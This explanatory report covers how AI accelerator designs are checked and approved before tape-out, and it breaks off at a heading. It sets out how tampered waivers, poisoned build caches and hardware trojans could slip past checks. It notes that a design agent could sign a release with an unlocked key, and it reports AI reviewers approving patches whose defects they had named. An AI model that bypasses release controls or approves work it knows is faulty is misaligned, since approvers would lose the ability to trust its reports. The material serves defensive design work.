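# Approval and verification controls on the design and release of AI chips

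## How an AI chip gets from specification to silicon, and where it is approved

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to train or run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) are the best-known examples. Engineers write the design as code, and software turns that code into a drawing of billions of transistors and the wires between them. Most companies that design accelerators own no factory, so they send the finished drawing to a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. The industry calls this step tape-out. The foundry, in most cases TSMC of Taiwan, then builds the chip in silicon layer by layer.

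Engineers can fix a mistake before tape-out by editing a file, but afterwards a fix usually requires new masks (the patterned plates the foundry uses to expose each layer) and months of waiting. Whoever has the authority to approve tape-out therefore decides, in practice, what gets built. But the design is too large for anyone to check by eye, so the approver relies on reports from software and other people.

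### From specification to layout file

A chip starts as a specification, a written account of what it must compute, how fast, and on how much power. Design engineers turn this into register-transfer level code (RTL), which describes the values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. Verification engineers then run test programs on a simulation of the RTL and compare the results with those of a reference model, a simpler program they trust to give the right answer. They also track coverage, the share of the design's possible situations that the tests have exercised. Verification took roughly half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, an industry survey by a maker of chip design software.

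Next, electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the RTL into a layout and checks it. The first step, synthesis, translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Placement and routing tools then give every gate a position and draw the wires. The resulting layout file, usually in GDSII or OASIS format, holds the geometry of every layer.

Equivalence-checking software compares the netlist with the RTL, and a layout-versus-schematic check works out the circuit from the layout's geometry and compares it with the netlist. No tool can prove that the RTL matches all of the specification, which is mostly prose, so engineers depend on the tests they thought to write. If those tests miss a hidden addition to the RTL, it could pass every later comparison, because the netlist and the layout would reproduce it exactly.

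Companies divide the work differently, but the files usually change hands roughly like this:

| Stage | What it produces | Who usually holds it | What lets the work move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Written requirements | Architects at the design company | Architecture review |
| RTL | Source code in a repository | Design engineers | Code review |
| Functional verification | Tests, simulation logs, coverage reports | Verification engineers | Agreement that coverage is sufficient and no serious bug is open |
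| Synthesis | Netlist | Implementation engineers | Equivalence check against the RTL |
| Placement and routing | Layout file | Implementation engineers or a contractor | Physical design review |
| Sign-off checks | Check reports and a list of waivers | Design company, with copies to the foundry | Clean results, or the foundry's consent to each exception |
| Tape-out | Final layout file and a tape-out request | Design company, then foundry | Release approval at the design company and acceptance by the foundry |
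| Mask making | Mask data, then masks | Foundry or a separate mask maker | Mask inspection and, at some suppliers, the customer's approval |
| Fabrication | Wafers | Foundry | Measurements and electrical tests on the wafer |
| Packaging | Finished chips | Foundry or packaging company | Assembly inspection and electrical tests |
| Testing of first samples | Test results and a bug list | Design company | Approval for volume production, or a decision to revise the chip |

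### Passing the checks and approving the release

Shortly before tape-out, the design company runs the sign-off checks. These include the layout-versus-schematic comparison, checks of timing (whether signals arrive within a clock tick) and power delivery, and the design rule check (DRC), which tests whether the layout's geometry follows the foundry's manufacturing rules, such as the minimum width of a wire. GlobalFoundries' *6.0 Essential Tapeout Checklist* requires a design to pass the DRC before it can be submitted.

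Release approval is a decision by authorised people that the foundry may build a chip from a particular design file. Trade usage does not clearly separate this decision from the automated checks on the file. AnySilicon's *The Ultimate Signoff (TapeOut) Checklist*, for instance, defines sign-off as a "formal approval process" and then turns to those checks. Clean reports show only that one version of a file passed one set of tests. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can still fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if a block is correct, coverage reaches its target and the software boots on an emulator (hardware that imitates the chip before it exists). Timing and geometry checks also do not search for a circuit that somebody added on purpose.

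Published advice on human review is mostly about how to run the review well. SSCS-OSE's *IC Tapeout Procedure*, written for open-source chip designers, recommends a formal meeting before tape-out where several engineers go through the design, the layout and the simulation results. NASA's guide to custom chips for spacecraft tells teams to pick reviewers with the right expertise, send them the documents in advance and settle on a format for action items. The checklist in *Chip Tapeout Design Flow* includes inspecting the clock wiring by eye. Companies that design accelerators rarely publish who signs the release or whether one signature is enough.

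The foundry receives the release as a request with instructions attached. *System and method for customized tape-out requests for integrated circuit manufacturing* (Tsao, Feng and Tseng, 2005), a TSMC patent application, describes software that loads a mask tooling template based on the customer's first answers. A wrong answer on such a form can presumably ruin a chip as thoroughly as a wrong layout, so the approver has to check both the form and the layout.

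Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists the deadlines for shared wafers, on which several designs share one mask set and its cost. Europractice offers access to these wafers to universities and smaller companies. For the 7 nm run of April 2026, customers had to reserve by 23 December, sign by 6 February, deliver a trial layout by 11 March and the final one by 5 April, with tape-out on 7 April. The three and a half weeks between the two layouts leave time to find problems, but the design can also change in that time, so an approval of the trial file does not cover the final one.

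AI tools already produce part of the evidence that approvers read. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of 604 survey participants report using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. The leading uses are debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage. If the same AI system writes the tests and summarises the coverage, an approver who reads only the summary has no independent way to see what the tests missed.

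### Late changes and waived failures

When engineers find a bug late, they often patch the netlist or the layout directly instead of repeating the whole flow. They record the patch as an engineering change order (ECO). According to the circuit-board supplier AllPCB, an ECO can come before, during or after tape-out. A small fix after tape-out may change only a few metal layers (the wiring above the transistors), so the foundry can reuse the other masks. A larger fix can change many layers.

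Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, call a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of human chip design, because it undoes finished work and risks adding new bugs. It also invalidates the approvals already given, since the reviews and sign-off reports cover the earlier version. A team close to its deadline may not have time to repeat the checks. A full design rule check runs for many hours, according to the trade site SemiWiki, which describes a faster tool for rechecking small changes. Such a tool helps an engineer try out repairs, but the changed file still needs its own full set of reports before release. Someone other than the engineer who made the patch should approve it, knowing what changed and why.

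A waiver is a different kind of exception: an agreement to let a failed check stand, because the error barely affects the chip or because a complicated rule has produced a false alarm. Ferguson (2018) writes in *When is a DRC error not an error?* that the foundry and the design company must both agree that the error is insignificant. The guide *Design rule check (DRC)*, on preparing a 65 nm chip for TSMC, lists errors that had previously received waivers, including areas where metal density was slightly below the required minimum and electrostatic-discharge errors inside input and output cells that the designer cannot modify. To request a density waiver, the designer submits a picture of the area with the required and achieved values. The designer has to repair other errors, such as antenna violations, in which a large piece of metal picks up enough current during manufacture to destroy the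 transistor connected to it.

Waivers are risky because the software drops waived errors from its list, and the report comes out clean. Tech Design Forum's *Improving SoC productivity through automatic design rule waiver processing for legacy IP* warns that in the traditional method, engineers edited the foundry's rule file by hand, with no guarantee that the edited rules would still be sound at final sign-off. A careless or dishonest edit could switch off a check over more of the chip than anyone had agreed to. An approver who sees "zero errors" therefore also needs the list of waivers, whether the summary came from an engineer or an AI tool.

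Two safeguards are on record. A method published by Design & Reuse, a site for the trade in ready-made circuit blocks, attaches a checksum (a short number computed from the data) to waived shapes to reveal accidental changes. It does not stop someone who can change the shapes and recompute the checksum. PR Newswire's *Mentor Graphics Calibre Auto-Waivers Implemented by TowerJazz to Reduce Tapeout Cycle Time* describes the second safeguard, in which the foundry TowerJazz ran its own design rule check (DRC) on each arriving file before making masks and filtered out only the waivers it had agreed to. This catches a doctored DRC report, but not a wrong function drawn in geometry that passes the design rules.

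### What happens to the layout after hand-over

SoC Labs' *Tape Out* describes tape-out as the point where designers send a design to the wafer factory, possibly with a step in between to combine it with other designs on a shared wafer. The layout keeps changing after that. Light blurs shapes smaller than its wavelength, so the shapes on the mask are deliberately distorted to print correctly on the silicon. TSMC's *Mask Services* describes this conversion, called optical proximity correction, as routine for advanced masks. Mask makers also "fracture" the data, breaking complicated outlines into simple shapes that their writing machines can draw. The masks therefore never match the layout file bit for bit, and a customer cannot confirm them by comparing checksums.

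Some suppliers let customers check the mask data before the masks are made. TSMC (2000) announced eJobview, a web viewer for mask data, for designers "who require this step"; some had previously flown to Hsinchu or San Jose to look at the images. Toppan's *Order Support Services* describes how the mask maker's customers view the job deck, the file that arranges the patterns on each mask, and approve it electronically. Toppan starts manufacture when it receives that approval. Compugraphics, another mask maker, explains in *Verifying Your Data* that data preparation manipulates the design and sets its tone and mirroring, so it encourages customers to approve the processed data before any costs arise. The Japanese foundry USJC lists "JDV Sign-off" among the services on its customer portal, next to a status report on mask making; in the trade, JDV usually stands for job deck view.

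These reviews are good at catching gross mistakes, such as a mirrored layer or a misplaced block. A person scrolling through billions of shapes is unlikely to notice a few altered gates, and may be looking at images generated by the supplier's own system. TSMC's announcement dates from its 0.13-micron generation, and the mask makers serve many kinds of customers, so we can't tell from these sources what the buyer of a 2 nm accelerator can see today.

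### What a mistake costs, and how often first silicon fails

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) estimate in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a set of masks for N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, costs more than $30 million, and that a whole leading-edge chip project costs over $400 million and takes teams of hundreds 18 to 36 months. These are round, unsourced estimates, and the three work at Verkor, which is building an AI agent to reduce such costs and so has a reason to stress them. If the estimates are roughly right, the masks account for less than a tenth of the project's cost, and lost time may well do more damage than the expense of the masks.

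On the shared-wafer schedule, the 7 nm run that taped out on 7 April had an estimated shipping date of 6 August, 121 days later. A 16 nm run with the same tape-out date needed 88 days. Both are small prototype batches. A 2 nm accelerator probably takes longer, and it must then be packaged, often with stacks of memory, before anyone can test it properly. Engineers can sometimes work around a fault in software. If they cannot, the company orders a respin, a revised chip with at least some new masks, and has to wait for fabrication and packaging again.

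Respins, in which a chip is revised and manufactured again, are now normal. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, by the company's chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips had first-silicon success, meaning a first version good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Foster said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that it had earlier been around 30% for years, then 24%.

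The fall is steep, but 320 of the 604 participants worked on custom chips, so 5% is only about 16 people if everyone answered the question. The older figures need even more caution. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, so results from before and after the change can't be compared directly. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, although some questions in 2024 had many missing answers. The 2026 survey also had a strong representation of processor and accelerator projects, which involve difficult chips.

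Foster writes that the study does not establish that processor content, AI acceleration, security requirements or any other single factor lowers first-silicon success; several things are changing at once. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that certain large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. For them, a first tape-out is partly an experiment, and approving it is a smaller decision than approving volume production. Even so, most of the chips that needed respins had presumably passed their sign-off checks, so a clean report is weak evidence that a chip is correct.

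### Four ways a wrong chip gets released

Only honest error has plentiful evidence from practice. The same Synopsys executive said that faulty logic remains the most prominent reason for respins, and he traced many design errors to changed or misunderstood specifications. The remedy is better tests and more careful reviews, which don't require suspecting anyone in the process.

A malicious insider is harder to stop, because the same person can write the RTL, the test that should expose the sabotage, and perhaps the waiver too. US prosecutors have charged engineers with stealing chip designs, so insiders do have access to them. But the public evidence for hardware trojans, which are deliberate hidden changes to a chip's circuitry, comes almost entirely from researchers' demonstrations. No company that designs accelerators has publicly confirmed finding one in its products.

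Compromised tools and purchased blocks can introduce flaws without involving anyone on the design team. A modern chip contains many blocks from outside suppliers, some delivered as finished geometry that the buyer cannot easily read, and every design passes through EDA software that its users cannot inspect. Ordinary defects from these sources are common. Older blocks, for example, often fail newer design rules, which is one reason waivers exist. Deliberate tampering with a block or tool is so far a subject of research, but well-intentioned design choices may make it easier. Ashish Darbari, head of the verification company Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that simple power optimisations that leave some signal values undefined could open a block to trojans.

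A chip design can also change after hand-over. Every advanced chip is legitimately altered during mask preparation, and mistakes there are common enough that mask makers ask for a final check. Researchers have also built, and tried to detect, the kind of circuitry a foundry or mask maker could secretly add, but no commercial case has been publicly confirmed. This is only mildly reassuring, since a good trojan escapes ordinary tests and a company that found one would have reasons to keep quiet. A second approver at tape-out can stop an insider who acts alone, but can't control what a supplier later does to the masks.

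## Two-person approval and signed records for chip code

RTL and the scripts that run EDA tools are text files, and engineers keep them in the same kind of repositories as software, where every version of a file is stored with the name of whoever changed it. Software companies have published rules to prevent one engineer, or a thief with that engineer's password, from slipping code into a release. Those rules work well for chip code but less well for the layout file, because nobody can read it.

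### What the software rules require

The best-known rules are in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Its older Build track covers turning code into a finished product. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source track, which covers writing and reviewing code (SLSA, 2025).

SLSA's *Source*, the text of the newer track, defines four levels. Level 1 requires version control, and Level 2 requires an unbroken history with signed records of how each version was created. At Level 3, the repository must enforce the organisation's own technical rules, such as required tests. Level 4 also requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change on a protected branch, the line of development from which releases are made.

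A trusted person must be a human, so two AI agents cannot satisfy Level 4. If an agent submits a change under its own identity, two people must review it. If an engineer submits the agent's code under her own name, she counts as one of the two whether or not she has read it, so only one other person has to review it. The specification also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as a bot that moves code between repositories, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A design agent that follows one engineer's instructions would probably violate the intent of that condition, and a chip company has good reason not to exempt it.

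Several of SLSA's detailed rules affect late changes. Approval applies to the final version, so an edit made during review needs review too. If a team switches a rule off to rush in a fix, it has to restart its claim of continuous enforcement from a later version. The repository must show reviewers a readable comparison of old and new text, but SLSA only recommends this for other kinds of file. The requirement therefore covers RTL and tool scripts but not most of what matters in a layout file. SLSA's format for reporting results lists Levels 0 to 3 but has no value for Level 4, so a foundry that wanted proof of two-person approval would have to ask for the detailed review records.

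The Build track centres on build provenance, a signed statement of which system built a product, from which source and with which settings. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the statement. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot alter another or reach the signing key.

SLSA (2026) uses a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, to explain why isolation matters. The attackers used a misconfigured workflow to plant code in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. When the next release build loaded the cache, their code took a signing credential from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious packages. All carried valid provenance naming the correct repository and workflow. A chip team's build platform is the computer cluster that runs synthesis, placement and routing. If the team reuses results from earlier runs to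 save time, a tampered result could presumably reach the final layout in the same way, with an accurate signed record.

in-toto, an open-source framework, covers a whole chain of steps. The project owner signs a plan that lists the steps and the people or systems allowed to perform each one. (in-toto calls this plan a "layout", which has nothing to do with chip geometry.) Whenever someone performs a step, the software records the command and the files involved. The plan also defines how the files in one step connect to those in the next, according to CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. For a chip, it could require that placement start from exactly the netlist that synthesis produced. An engineer who patched the netlist by hand in between would break the chain, unless the plan had a step for late patches and named who may perform it. in-toto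 also publishes a general format for attestations, meaning authenticated statements about a set of files, and SLSA's records use it.

The third tool is a transparency log, a list of signed records. The operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Rekor, from the Sigstore project, is a widely used public log.

At least one chip maker, NVIDIA, documents using all three, though only for software. Its *Supply Chain Verification* explains how customers can check the SLSA provenance, in-toto attestations and Rekor entries of a software product called AICR. AICR's container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run) reach Build Level 3, and its command-line programs reach Level 2. NVIDIA also signs every container image in its public catalogue. No accelerator company appears to have published an account of using these methods on its RTL or layout files, although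 some may use them privately. Hoag (2024), in *Left of Fab*, finds the chip design process opaque and attributes this more to gaps in the literature than to trade secrecy. He lists untraceable modifications to reusable circuit blocks among the risks in that process, and says that someone could also corrupt the tests.

### From a hash to a release record

A cryptographic hash is a short number that software computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the foundry and the design company compute the same hash, they hold identical files.

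A hash does not show who made a layout file, whether the circuit works or whether anyone inspected it. If the layout contains a hardware trojan, its hash will still match as long as the file is unchanged. A mismatch does not prove tampering either, because GDSII files contain timestamps, so exporting the same geometry twice can produce two different hashes. The layout's hash also cannot verify the masks.

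Anyone who can replace a file can also recompute its hash, as with the checksums on waived shapes. A digital signature addresses this by combining the hash with the signer's private key. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not forge one. A valid signature shows only that somebody or something used the private key. A design agent running on a workstation where an approver's key is unlocked could sign a release by itself, so the key belongs on a separate device that requires the approver's physical presence.

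A signature on the layout alone would leave out the evidence behind the approval. The approvers should instead sign a manifest, a file that lists the hash of the layout and ties it to everything they relied on. For a chip, a sensible manifest might contain:

| Entry | What it records | What it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTL version | The exact repository version that synthesis used | RTL that someone edited after review |
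| Tools and rules | Tool versions, settings, and hashes of scripts and foundry rule files | A rule file with a check switched off |
| Design steps | Hashes of the files going into and out of each step | A patch made outside the approved flow |
| Check reports | Hashes of the full reports, each naming the file it tested | A clean report that belongs to an earlier layout |
| Waivers | Every waived error, the reason, and who agreed to it | A waiver added after approval |
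| Tape-out form | The instructions sent to the foundry with the layout | A changed mask instruction |

NVIDIA's software records include something close to a signed waiver list. For each released image, the company publishes the known vulnerabilities it has examined and dismissed, with its reasons, and ties the list to the hash of that exact image. NVIDIA warns that an empty list means only that it has claimed no exceptions, and the image may still have vulnerabilities. The same caution applies to an empty list of waivers. NVIDIA also tells users to verify the hash rather than the version label, since someone can move a label to a different image, just as someone can give the name "final" to a different file.

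A k-of-n rule accepts a manifest only when at least k of n named people have signed it. in-toto's *Metadata Model* provides for this check by having the verifying software take a list of keys and a threshold. Under a three-of-five rule, a release can go ahead while two signers are away, and a thief needs three keys. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting at least three of the five is about 0.12%, compared with 0.25% for getting both keys under a two-of-two rule. The three-of-five rule loses this advantage if all five keys are stored on one server.

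Finally, the company enters the signed manifest, or only its hash, in an append-only log. Most such logs use a Merkle tree. The operator's software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes those, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains. Altering an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the alteration. The operator needs only about 20 hashes to prove that an entry is in a log of a million.

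The log makes tampering detectable but doesn't stop a bad release. A dishonest operator could show different roots to different people, so users need to compare the roots they receive. A public entry also reveals when a chip company released a design, so the company might prefer a log shared only with its foundry and an outside auditor.

### An illustrative release with three of five signatures

In this invented example, five people hold release keys for a new accelerator: the heads of architecture, verification, physical design and security, and an engineer at an outside firm. The foundry received their public keys in person months earlier and has agreed to accept a layout only if at least three of them have signed it.

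1. On Monday the team freezes the layout file. Its SHA-256 hash begins with 7c1e, and the build system writes that hash into the manifest with the entries listed above.
2. The heads of verification, physical design and security read the reports, recompute the hash on their own machines and sign the manifest. The company adds it to the log.
3. On Tuesday night an engineer finds a signal that arrives slightly late. He moves a few wires and saves the new layout under the old name. The fix seems too small to mention.
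4. On Wednesday the company uploads the layout and the manifest. The foundry finds three valid signatures, then computes the hash of the layout it received. The result begins with d94a, so the foundry stops the release and calls the company.

The company can't tell from the two hashes whether the engineer repaired a wire or added a trojan. It has to compare the two layouts shape by shape, decide whether it wants the change, and repeat the sign-off checks on the new file. It then needs a new manifest and three new signatures.

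If the engineer had also edited the manifest to match his file, the signature checks would have failed. But if he had made the change before Monday's freeze, every hash and signature would have been valid, and only a reviewer or a test could have caught it. The scheme also depends on how the foundry got the public keys. If they had arrived through the same account as the layout, a thief with access to that account could have replaced them too. The manifest protects the design only until it reaches the foundry, unless the foundry signs its own record linking the accepted layout to the mask data.

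An AI agent could assemble this manifest and summarise it for the three signers, but their signatures should cover the full reports, and they should open those files directly.

### What a second reviewer adds

For changes made before the freeze, safety depends on how often reviewers miss things together. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a planted flaw with probability m, and their misses have correlation r, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 that they always fail together. The probability that both miss it is

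r × m + (1 − r) × m²

One way to read the formula is that in a share r of cases the second reviewer simply repeats the first one's result, and in the remaining cases judges independently. With m = 0.3:

| Correlation r | Both miss the flaw | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 27.9% | 7% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

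At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still helps, but the chance that both miss a flaw is more than twice as high as with independent reviewers. A less skilled second reviewer can be more useful if their misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If that person misses 60% of planted flaws, 18% get past both reviewers, slightly fewer than with two equally good reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5.

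Human reviewers' misses are also correlated, for instance when the reviewers trained together, read the same summary or trust the same author. Nobody seems to have published a value of r for human or AI reviewers of chip code.

### Why two AI reviewers may miss the same flaw

Two AI reviewers built on the same model share its training data and therefore many of its blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when a model reviews code written by a model from its own family without an external specification, it can only compare the code with itself, and the chance that both models miss an error approaches the chance that one does. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests giving the reviewer the written specification and a reference model that somebody else built, both of which chip teams already have.

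Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistake, though not on chip code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so buying a second model from another supplier may not secure an independent opinion.

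Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. An AI reviewer could similarly approve a faulty circuit because it would have made the same mistake.

A newer test in a different field had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. This favours letting one reviewer's specific objection stop a chip release until a person has examined it, instead of counting votes, although this rule causes more false alarms. The formula above assumes such a rule, since it counts a flaw as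 missed only when both reviewers miss it.

The 60% and the 87% describe which wrong answer the models chose after they had failed, while r describes whether they fail on the same flaws. The two are probably correlated, but neither figure is a value of r, so a company that wants to know r has to measure it on its own reviewers.

An AI reviewer can also identify a defect and still approve the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku at a high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews had named the defect. Signers who see only the word "passed" would not learn of these defects. Rejections were easier to trust because 216 of the 232 in the study came with a concrete demonstration of the fault, which an engineer can repeat.

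### Do reviewers understand what they approve?

The main objection to two-person approval is that people approve changes they have not understood, so the second signature adds delay but little safety. Evidence from software teams that use AI to write code supports much of this objection.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, AI contributed to about 90% of pull requests. The volume of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review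 rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, down from about 39% to 21%. Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from roughly 56% to 69%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, but many developers report that their own reviews have become less thorough. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who compared their work with the time before AI-written code, 47% said they more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less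 often. Changes that the author could not explain had become more common for 49% and less common for 26%. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests). Only 9% of the people invited took part, so the survey may overrepresent overworked reviewers, if they were keener to answer, or underrepresent them, if they were too busy.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. This offers a chip company little reassurance, because engineers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and they would not notice a well-hidden trojan. A chip company also cannot reverse a change after release, as a software team can. Neither study covers chip code, though, and hardware teams may review more carefully because mistakes cost them more.

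Overload could cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If pressure raises each reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 45% and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, then by the formula both miss a planted flaw about 33% of the time. One careful reviewer working alone would miss it 30% of the time.

Even so, a second approver who understands little of a change prevents some attacks. A thief with one stolen password cannot merge a change unnoticed, and an insider has to show the change to a colleague who may ask about it. The records also show who approved each change. These controls guard against one person acting alone, but not against hidden flaws, and a company should not claim that they do more.

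Companies can also make careful reading possible again. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues rated organisational support and resources for review as most helpful, along with requiring authors to clean up and check their changes before submitting them. Those who used AI for review were no less likely to struggle with the volume, although 78% of respondents thought that it had improved the quality of their reviews. People who already had too much to review may have been the ones who turned to AI, so the survey can't show that the tools fail to help.

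A chip company can save reviewers' attention by requiring two people only for important changes, such as those to the block that holds the keys, a tool script or a waiver file, and not for minor ones such as a corrected comment in a test. Each of the two should be able to explain the change to the other. Release approval is also rare compared with code review, perhaps a few times a year for one design, so a company can give its signers several days and access to the engineers.

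A company can test how well two-person review works by planting harmless flaws in a copy of the design and sending that copy through normal review. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 12 of 40 planted flaws, and both miss the same 8. Then each reviewer's miss rate, m, is 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.2, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.52. Forty flaws give only a rough estimate, and reviewers who know about the exercise will read more carefully than usual. The same test works for two AI reviewers or for a person paired with an AI, and the company can repeat it whenever it changes models.

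## US defence guidance for custom chips

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has two ways of keeping sabotaged chips out of its weapons. The older one is accreditation, in which the department approves the companies that may work on its custom chips. Under the newer one, which dates from 2022, officials rank each chip by the harm that sabotage could do, and the ranking determines which attacks its makers have to guard against.

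Defence documents call custom chips application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). Engineers also use that term for commercial chips such as Google's TPU, but the defence rules mostly cover chips made for a military customer.

### Accredited suppliers

In 2004 the department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, set up an office to guarantee defence and intelligence agencies a supply of trustworthy chips. A 2016 workshop record from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, dates the Trusted Foundry programme to the same year. The National Academies also report that the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a defence agency, later became the office's sole manager.

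DMEA accredits suppliers for each main stage of chip production: design, masks, manufacture, packaging and testing. The accreditation rules cover a supplier's people, facilities, computer systems and own suppliers, according to Rambus, a company that sells security blocks for chips.

Department of Defense Instruction 5200.44 requires the use of these suppliers. In the version archived in 2016, chip products and services for the systems it covers "shall be procured from a trusted supplier using trusted processes" that DMEA has accredited. This applies when the chip is "custom-designed, custom-manufactured, or tailored for a specific DoD military end use". An off-the-shelf processor does not meet that description, even if it is used in a weapon.

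A buyer learns little about any particular layout file from the supplier's accreditation. An engineer at an accredited company could still add a hidden circuit, although background checks and controlled computers make this harder. The Department of Defense's *DoD Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress, describes a wider plan for critical components that includes software protection and a supply chain review by the Defense Intelligence Agency, as well as accreditation.

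### Why the department wanted an alternative

Accreditation works only if an accredited company can make the chip. The first trusted foundry belonged to IBM, which transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7 nm chips in 2018. The Department of Defense counts chips at 7 nm and below as leading-edge, so it could not get leading-edge chips from the supplier it had relied on.

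The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the government, examined the problem for the Army. It attributes the shortage of trusted supply to slow technical progress at the trusted foundries, mistakes by US companies, the enormous cost of entering the market, and state-subsidised foreign competitors. More accreditation would not fix any of these. A programme that insisted on an accredited foundry might have to settle for an older, slower chip.

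The department responded with "quantifiable assurance", which means buying from commercial foundries and collecting evidence that the chips are sound. In 2022 the department's Inspector General evaluated the move away from trusted foundries. Congress also wanted a review. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* (microelectronics quantifiable assurance) cites a July 2022 committee report that describes the department's chip security strategy as based on a decision to work with partners.

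Such a method would give the military access to the best chips, and it could catch sabotage at a supplier that everyone trusts. But it needs evidence about designs too large for anyone to inspect in full. Nobody has the data to calculate how likely sabotage is, because there is no publicly confirmed case of a sabotaged commercial accelerator. The levels that NSA published in July 2022 sort attacks into classes but do not assign them probabilities, so they are less quantitative than the word "quantifiable" suggests.

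### How a chip gets its level

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance, LoA1 to LoA3, which are unrelated to SLSA's levels for software. NSA wrote it with the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a group of defence organisations that help military programmes check hardware and software. The guidance defines hardware assurance as confidence, supported by evidence, that a chip contains nothing unexpected "due to the influence of an adversary or known vulnerabilities" that an adversary could use. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary design errors, the main cause of respins, unless an attacker could exploit them.

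The first step is to rank the whole system, such as an aircraft, by what would happen if it failed or an enemy took control of it:

- At LoA1, the government would lose some capability, but the military's essential capabilities would remain available.
- At LoA2, the consequences would be grave. Essential capabilities might suffer, but backups could replace them, and the failure would not spread across many other systems.
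- At LoA3, the failure would interrupt essential capabilities. It might also spread across many systems at once and threaten the survival of the US government.

The Milestone Decision Authority, the official who approves the programme's major stages, makes the final decision on this ranking. Each critical component then starts at the system's level, and the programme may lower that level after analysing the effects of the component's failure. In an LoA3 system, a component stays at LoA3 if its failure would end the mission or degrade it unacceptably. It drops to LoA2 if the damage would be partial and acceptable, and to LoA1 if negligible.

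A part does not qualify for a lower level of assurance (LoA) just because its job seems unimportant. NSA gives the example of a simple power-distribution component whose sabotage could be catastrophic. It also says that no networked component should have a lower level than another with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. This could matter for an accelerator, which exchanges large amounts of data with the processor and memory around it. If it shares an unfiltered connection with an LoA3 component, it needs LoA3 too, even if its own task is unimportant, such as sorting photographs.

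NSA illustrates the process with an aircraft at LoA3. Its ground speed sensor ends up at LoA1, its flight controls at LoA2 and its encrypted communications at LoA3, according to a reader's comment on security expert Schneier's blog post *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022). The reader was understandably surprised, because under NSA's rule, flight controls can drop to LoA2 only if their failure would do partial, acceptable damage. The aircraft may have backup controls, or NSA may have chosen the levels to show all three. Either way, the assigned level depends heavily on how a programme describes a failure, and a lower level means less work.

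### Which attacks count at each level

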